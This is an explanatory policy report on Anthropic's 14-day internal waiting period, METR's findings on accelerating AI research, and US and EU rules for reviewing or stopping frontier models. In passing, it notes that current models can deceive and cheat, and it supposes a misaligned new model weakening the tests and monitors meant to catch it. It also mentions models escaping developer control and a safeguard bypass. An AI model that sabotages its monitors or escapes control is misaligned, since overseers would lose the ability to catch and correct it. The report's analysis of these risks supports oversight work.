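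A waiting period slows AI progress without stopping it. At today's speeds, a 14-day wait probably makes little difference, while 60 to 90 days could slow progress noticeably. Either would matter more if AI research sped up greatly, which is what worries Amodei.

### The feedback loop

Developers use AI models to build more capable models, which then help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei says today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon.

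In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic published some figures on the partial form in June 2026. It reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but conceded that this almost certainly overstated the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Another of its figures, which Tom's Hardware reported, is closer to the loop itself. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. Faster training code lets a company do more training on the same chips.

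Neither figure measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

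METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, roughly 80 percent by its estimate, according to Infobae. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff believed AI was helping them far more than this. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, people using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A large gain for one person can be a small one for the company, because someone who finishes a day's coding in an hour may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

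Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A doubled pace does not yet amount to runaway progress. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident.

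### The rule and the proposed law

Under Anthropic's rule, when the company trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody there may use it for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. These terms come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and mostly hostile account. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes the barred use as improving the capabilities of future models. Older models can continue doing research during the wait. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

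Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" one of five principles for legislation. He compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. For the legal version, he suggested 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

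As a commitment device, a waiting period has an advantage over a promise to pause. It starts whenever a new model arrives, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic also has to keep the rule often, and loses two weeks each time. Concern for its reputation is therefore more likely to make the company keep this rule than a promise to stop when models reach a set level of danger.

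The rule prevents Anthropic from using a new model to develop its successor as soon as the new model is ready. Anthropic still decides whether a model advances the frontier and which work counts as safety work, and it can amend the rule, as it amended its earlier policy.

If the waiting period ends without a decision, the model may be used for AI research by default. If staff find something alarming on day 10, the waiting period will not keep the model out of research on day 15. Someone has to decide to extend it or invoke a different rule. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency would also have that power.

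The effect of a waiting period also depends heavily on when it starts. Starting it when the finished model is ready would impose a real delay, whereas a period that started at the end of pretraining could run out during further training, before anyone had a model worth using.

### Six weeks without a training run

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had separately delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

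According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Freedom Bunker reports that dozens of technical staff had moved from capabilities teams to alignment and security, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company had locked down the computing clusters holding its most sensitive models. Anthropic was also delaying general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

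The figure of 18,000 reflects a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much safer the company became, because a few serious flaws can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. The transfer of staff is better evidence that the delay had a purpose, because people who move to security are no longer working on the next model, and that loss will last longer than the six weeks.

Freedom Bunker quotes a critic on X who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and passing the delay off as moral restraint. The company's share prospectus is some evidence against this. In it, Anthropic said in late October, before the original start date, that it would postpone the start by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic may have had other reasons too, but it did not invent this one after missing a November deadline.

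The six-week delay postpones the creation of a model, while the 14-day rule postpones one use of a model that already exists. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers and their current models could still look for better training methods, which would make the January run more productive and may make up for some of the lost time.

### How much would a wait slow the loop?

A simple calculation shows how the length of the wait affects the pace. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

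Let C be the capability of the best model, and suppose that progress at any moment is proportional to it:

dC/dt = rC

Choose r so that C doubles every 90 days. Now add a rule that only models older than W days may contribute to research. Progress then depends on how capable the best model was W days ago:

dC/dt = rC(t − W)

After a while, growth settles down to a steady rate, λ. At that rate, the best permitted model is weaker than the newest one by a factor of exp(−λW), so

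λ = r·exp(−λW)

Since λ is on both sides of the equation, a computer has to find it by trial and error. The table gives the results. Its last column is for a much faster loop, in which C would double every 30 days without the rule.

| Waiting period | Doubling time (90 days with no wait) | Growth in a year (same case) | Doubling time (30 days with no wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 17-fold | 30 days |
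| 14 days | 99 days | 13-fold | 39 days |
| 60 days | 125 days | 7.5-fold | 60 days |
| 90 days | 140 days | 6-fold | 72 days |

The reader can check the 60-day entry in the last column by hand. If C doubles every 60 days, the best model from 60 days ago is half as capable as the newest. Research therefore runs at half speed, and a doubling that would have taken 30 days takes 60.

A 14-day wait adds only nine days to each 90-day doubling. A 90-day wait adds 50 days rather than 90, because slower progress also means that the waiting models are less far ahead of those already doing research. In the fast loop, a 90-day wait makes each doubling take 2.4 times as long, compared with about 1.6 times in the slower one. The best argument for Amodei's comparison with a control rod is that a fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow and a greater effect as it speeds up, without anyone having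 to notice the change and tighten the rule.

The equation assumes that older models keep working during the wait and that nothing the barred model produces reaches the researchers. It leaves out any shortage of chips or data. It also treats capability as a quantity that can meaningfully double, though a benchmark score can't.

It also assumes that all progress comes from AI, which is plainly false today. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI contributes roughly 40 percent of current progress. If the rule slowed only that part, a 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from 90 days to about 94, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to about 109. The rule would slow progress more as AI did more of the work.

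Models also do not improve smoothly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If a new model arrives every month or two, each would still be the newest one available for research for several weeks under a 14-day wait. Under a 90-day wait, the July model would have become available in October, by which time Anthropic had trained two more.

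The loop could also be stronger than in the first equation, where a model twice as capable produces twice as much progress. Suppose it produces four times as much, so that dC/dt = C² in suitable units. If the first doubling takes 90 days, the second takes 45 and the third 22.5, and C becomes infinite on day 180. Any real system would run out of chips and electricity first, but the equation describes the kind of runaway loop that people fear.

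A 90-day wait prevents C from becoming infinite in a finite time. During the first 90 days, only models that existed at the start can contribute, and they can produce only a finite amount of progress. The same is true of each later 90-day period. If C starts at 1, and the older models were also at 1, it reaches 1.5 after 90 days, 2.3 after 180, 4 after 270, 8.7 after 360 and 27 after 450. The wait slows progress considerably, but C still grows faster and faster without limit.

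### What can anyone learn in 14 days?

Amodei defends the short period by arguing that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, but a delay is more useful if people can learn something before it ends.

OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra after only several days of tests, but needed another 25 days to judge its safeguards good enough for release. A two-week wait may therefore be long enough to find a serious problem but not to fix it. METR's investigation of Anthropic lasted 78 days, which would fit into a wait of 90 days but not one of 60.

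A waiting period is useful only if researchers have useful work to do during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. This supports a wait during which people examine the new model, but neither the 14 days nor the proposed 60 to 90 would do any good if a company let the model sit idle.

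### Where does capability research end and safety work begin?

Anthropic needs some exemption for safety work, because keeping the best model away from security and alignment would delay the work that the waiting period is meant to allow time for. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, and probably a better research assistant. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a security hole in the training system may also speed up that system.

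The way AI now helps with research makes a waiting period harder to apply. If a model ran whole research projects by itself, a company could comply by not starting them. But Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges, so most of its contribution is many small pieces of help to people whose work may serve several purposes. A new model could also help indirectly, for instance by writing training data for an older model that the rule still allows to do research.

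A company could deal with part of the problem by keeping the new model off the computers that hold the training code and letting only named safety teams use it. Such access controls are easier to enforce than a rule that requires each engineer to judge the purpose of a task. Some capability gains would still spread beyond the safety teams, but the controls could slow progress, even if by less than the equation implies.

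Exempting safety research from the waiting period would be particularly risky if a new model's aims differed from its developer's, because the model might weaken the tests and monitors meant to catch it. Safety staff have to run a model to study it, but they can do that without letting it design their monitoring system in its first two weeks. An exemption for research *on* the new model but not research *by* it would be safer, though it would also deprive safety teams of their best assistant.

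### Rivals who do not wait

In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rival developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Five months later it was delaying on its own. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company chose 14 days for itself but asked for 60 to 90 for everyone, and the difference roughly indicates how much time it thinks it can give up alone.

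Some people doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the company's earlier call for a global mechanism was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and more powerful models in November. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, replied to such criticism that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Amodei had likewise said in the essay that pacing did not mean halting training. Product launches are poor evidence either way of whether Anthropic wants to slow down, since the 14-day rule concerns what a model does inside the company.

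A law would remove the disadvantage among American companies, because all of them would wait. It would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. Suppose, in the illustration, that the American leader starts six months, or two doublings, ahead of a rival that does not have to wait and doubles its capability every 90 days. The rival would catch up in more than five years if the wait is 14 days, in about 21 months if it is 60 days, and in 16 to 17 months if it is 90 days.

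These figures rest on the generous assumption that the rival can match the leader's unrestricted pace. Amodei's answer, as thezvi summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter export controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right about the advantage, a 90-day wait is defensible for a year or so. It becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts without an agreement that also binds Chinese developers.

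### Checking from outside

A waiting period should be easier to check than a danger threshold, but an inspector would still depend on the company's internal records. The inspector needs to know when the model was ready, when it first did capability research, and what it did in between. If an engineer consults the new model on day five of the waiting period, only those records will show it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders depend on the company for such facts. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a May review, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. One problem was a staff survey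 that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

Anthropic could also black out anything confidential in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. The argument is reasonable, but it means that only people with access can do the checking, which is why Amodei's plan pairs the waiting period with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with employee-like access.

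A company could publish the date each model became ready, the date it was first used in capability research and the number of exemptions granted. Rivals would learn very little from this information, and outsiders could at least see whether the company claimed to have kept its promise.

### Would only a ban be enough?

Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Readers who agree may wonder why he wants to slow the loop rather than forbid it, especially since the equations show that a delay sets no upper limit.

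Amodei's own estimate of the time needed strengthens the objection. In the September essay he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the 90-day illustration, progress that would have taken 12 months takes a little over 13 with a 14-day wait and almost 19 with a 90-day one. At those rates, adding a full year would take about 21 months' worth of progress with a 90-day wait and nearly ten years' worth with a 14-day wait. A waiting period of the proposed length could provide a useful part of the time Amodei wants, but Anthropic's current one cannot.

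Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects the company would recognise its mistake and act on it. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined, which would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

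A ban would have to define what it covers. If it covered only a model that builds its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one person approve each step without understanding it. If it covered all AI help with AI research, it would outlaw the way Anthropic now writes most of its code. A waiting period is similarly hard to define, but it is easier to introduce now because it would only delay the work it wrongly covered. People who think that within a year or two AI systems will be improving their successors ever faster, and that nobody will know how to control the result, have little reason to be satisfied with a waiting period.

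### Who controls the agency?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point of the plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the large developers, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep smaller companies out.

The objection applies more to the power to extend the waiting period than to the fixed minimum of 60 or 90 days. Officials would need little discretion to enforce the minimum, so companies would still have to wait that long even if the agency were short of staff or captured by the industry's allies. But an agency that could renew the period without limit could in effect ban a particular company's model, and a government could use the threat of renewal to extract favours unrelated to safety.

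Congress could reduce that danger by capping the total length of extensions and requiring the agency to publish a reason that the company could challenge in court. But under a cap, a dangerous model would become available for research on a known date, whatever the agency had found. Anthropic and its American rivals would stay in roughly the same order, since each would lose the same number of days. This makes the law easier for a leading company to support, so Le Pogam's suspicion about incumbents has some force even if Amodei is sincere.

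## How do government review periods before release work?

Anthropic's 14-day rule governs what a new model may do inside the company. The US government has focused on a later step, release, and on getting access to models before the public does. What such a review can achieve depends largely on what happens if the period ends without a decision. If the developer may then release the model, officials who run out of time have only delayed it, but if the developer must wait for approval, officials can block the model by doing nothing.

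Since June 2026, the United States has had a voluntary review policy. A review can last up to 30 days, after which the developer may release its model whatever the reviewers think. That same month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to hold back a third, though no standing rule covered either step. Several bills would give officials legal power to block a model, but Congress has passed none of them.

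### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

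The developer decides when the review period starts and ends. It starts when the developer hands over access and ends on the planned release date, which the developer picks. The period can last at most 30 days, so a developer that offers ten is still taking part. The release needs no government approval, and the order contains no power to extend the period. The public may wait longer than the review period, because general release usually follows the partner stage, as the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

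The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Outsiders therefore cannot see where the threshold is. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), an earlier draft that the administration rejected in May would have given officials much longer, up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

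Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Hayes and colleagues note that a developer that opts out faces no legal penalty, although the government is a big customer and may be hard to refuse.

The president may have had little choice about making the review voluntary. A month earlier, in *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) had examined the statutes he might use to require one. They focused on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry to serve national defence, and found that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit neatly under any of the Act's powers. They thought courts would probably reject the other statutes as a basis for a mandatory review too.

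Section 3(c) is a weak example of a government binding itself. It denies officials a licensing power under one section of one order but leaves them free to use any other law, which they did ten days later.

### What a review can do without a veto

A review that cannot stop a release may still be worth having if it gives defenders time to prepare and they use it. Ball and Frazier proposed a testing period of two or three weeks for this purpose. If the testers found that a model could break into important systems, CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and businesses find and fix their weak points before the model came out.

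A head start also has drawbacks. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a security flaw in a current model that the next version fixes. A 30-day hold leaves every customer with the flaw for another month. The order also did not define "trusted partner", and a company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: its developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the period might be too short to find the problem. The order also provided no new money, so the agencies had to pay for the testing from their existing budgets.

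The framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office complained in a press release, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), that basic questions about the order's implementation remained open. In the letter her office published (2026), the senators argued that a rigorous and predictable review requires legislation.

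The agencies seem to have produced a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, written in the autumn by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists one among the administration's voluntary measures. But the terms of a voluntary framework mattered less by August than they had in June, because two developers had already learned what the government might do outside it.

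### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous systems, reconstructs what followed. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, except that it had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies, through a programme it ran jointly with the government.

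Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including its own employees. The order was an export-control directive, which is meant to keep sensitive American technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

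The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

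The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic redeployed Fable worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | NSA finding that a model passes a classified cyber threshold | A demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards |
| **Clock** | Up to 30 days before the planned release to partners | Open-ended; 19 days for Fable |
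| **Who decides on release** | The developer | The Commerce Department |
| **Way out** | The developer can decline to take part | The government lifts the order when satisfied |

The directive did not fit the danger. It allowed an American criminal to keep using the bypass but barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from using a model they might have helped to build. It ended access for everyone only because Anthropic could not block foreign users alone. A company with better records of its users' nationality would have kept the model running for Americans despite the flaw.

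Other developers also could not learn from the case how to avoid a similar withdrawal. Every frontier model has had some way around its safeguards, and the government never explained why this one justified a withdrawal. According to the office of Rep. Liccardo, a bipartisan group of House members asked the department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied and how it would apply them in future.

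The government's response had some merit. It acted within three days of the release on a problem that no rule had been written to address, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. Under the executive order alone, the government could have done nothing if Anthropic had refused to cooperate. Requiring that specific fix before Anthropic could fully reopen access was also sensible. But outsiders cannot tell whether the bypass was serious enough to justify taking the models away from everyone, because the evidence remains secret.

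### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. In an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed, and the general release followed the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

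No order compelled this delay. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI complied under protest. Refusing would have been risky, since the same department had made OpenAI's closest rival withdraw its best models two weeks earlier.

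The government had therefore complied with the wording of section 3(c) while still acquiring something close to a licensing power. The executive order removed the formal decision about whether a model may be released, but the government could still influence that decision through a request that a company could not comfortably refuse. In some respects, this is harder on developers than an open licensing rule. A licence has published criteria, and a company that is refused one can usually appeal, whereas OpenAI had only a negotiation with no stated end.

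### Four designs for a law

By December 2026, four proposals for a statutory power to block models were circulating. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposed by members of Congress. The fourth is a draft that Anthropic showed lawmakers privately before Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | When the government can act | Who examines the model | Who decides | If nobody decides |
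|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's revision) | When a model is dangerous | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Before every release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce | Release goes ahead if the model meets federal standards |
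| Anthropic's draft | When there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Release goes ahead |

The entries in the last column depend on the kind of power each proposal creates. A power to block has no effect until someone uses it, while a licensing requirement stops every release until someone grants a licence. Congress could reverse either default in the final wording, for instance by treating a licence application as approved if the regulator has not answered within 60 days.

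Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional proposals. It is the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research or impose a waiting period like Amodei's. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise due process and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

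The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would not apply for 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI's Astra went from first alarm to public launch in five weeks. During the 18 months, the government would have a strong power to stop models but few of the evaluators and standards needed to decide when to use it, roughly the position it was in on 12 June.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from adding their own obligations in several areas. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte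 has not signed on to it.

Anthropic's draft is the most protective of developers. The government could act only on a risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

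When a federal agency issues an order, a company can normally challenge it in court afterwards, and the judge decides whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had. Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would have to persuade a judge before issuing an order, and the judge would examine the technical evidence afresh. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of releasing the model.

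Anthropic probably supported the draft because it had lost two models in June to an order with no published grounds. A company spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policy that matched what Anthropic had been advocating since June. Hashim thinks the company let its fear of a capricious government outweigh its concern about dangerous models. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the clauses overriding state law were not precise enough and that the company would revise them. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Amodei's outline of 30 November again included government authority to block models found unsafe.

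The most important difference between these designs is who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Tests often leave a model in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. A developer that cannot show such a model is safe may have to withhold it under a licensing law, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to allow its release unless the department can show an imminent risk of mass casualties. If most frontier models fall into that zone, the burden of proof will decide more cases than the danger threshold will.

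None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### When the evaluator is late

A deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely for a regulator's decision. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, assessed a blueprint for federal legislation that would let developers release a model if CAISI had not finished its evaluation in time. It concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity" and would have real force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

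For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each release a major model about every two months. That makes 30 models a year, or one every 12 days. If a proper review takes one team of evaluators 30 days and the deadline is also 30 days, a team can finish in time only if it is free on the day the model arrives.

| Teams | Models reviewed in a year, if silence means permission | Wait before review begins after one year, if silence means refusal |
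|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 30 | About 18 months |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | About 3 months |
| 3 | 30 of 30 | None |

The wording of the law is the same in every row. With one team and release permitted by default, two out of three models are released unexamined. Congress can cause this by cutting a budget, without voting to weaken the rule. With release refused by default, the same shortage creates an 18-month queue, and companies complain loudly enough for everyone to notice. The permissive default is more dangerous for anyone relying on the review because its failure is easier to miss.

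Even three teams would fall behind, because launches bunch together. One developer's release often prompts its rivals to bring theirs forward, and a fourth model submitted in the same week would get no review. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could pick a crowded week or answer the evaluators' questions slowly. The usual remedy for slow answers is to pause the review period while evaluators wait, but this doesn't help with a shortage of staff. Evaluators who are short of time may also review less thoroughly as a deadline approaches. Drug approval has raised the same worry.

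Under a default of refusal, officials could block a model by leaving it unreviewed, and nobody would have to sign a refusal or defend one in court. After the events of June, developers have reason to take this risk seriously. But they would also want the evaluator to be well funded, since any shortage would delay their own products. Under a default of permission, by contrast, a developer that dislikes scrutiny benefits from an understaffed evaluator.

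The four proposals deal with capacity in different ways. FRONTIER, MONITOR and Anthropic's draft would all rely on outside organisations, which could grow faster than a government agency but would have to attract the same few specialists. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and sets no standards for who may be an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors in such a market to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

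The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government evaluators might be faster and more independent as long as there are only about five frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators could save further time because they work inside the company and can begin before the model is finished. If the review period starts only when a developer submits a completed model, that early start may help more than adding another team outside the company.

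### Stopping a model after release

The European Union (EU) acts after release instead. Its AI Act sets no waiting period for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and requires no official approval before release. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a Europe-wide danger. Officials may discuss the problem with the company first, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

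This partly avoids the staffing problem, since officials can concentrate on the few models that worry them and have no deadline to meet. But the public is exposed while they investigate. Officials also cannot recall published weights, so a power that begins at release may come too late for open-weight models.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, shares this weakness. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model during its first months, when people know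 least about it. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

Powers to stop AI systems are rare. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to work out for themselves when a system could restart.

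Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently classify reports of harm from AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, the missing element for informational, economic and social harms was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise that authority. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical means. The percentages are rough because models classified the reports, but they suggest that a legal power to order a shutdown will not be enough for agents unless someone has also built a way to carry out the order.

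### Has regulation delayed launches in Europe?

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that companies will withhold their models from strictly regulated markets. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by GovAI, tested this on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent of releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the United Kingdom.

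The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Most of the problems came from data protection law, especially uncertainty over whether companies could train models on personal data. Britain and the EU have broadly similar rules on this, but EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to clarify them. This suggests that part of the delay came from companies not knowing what the law required. A review period with a published length and criteria might cause less delay of that kind, though the review itself would also delay releases.

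The delays rarely kept the best models from Europeans. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a general capability index. The EU waited once, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late, though developers in the EU could build on the model from the first day. Delays also became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market.

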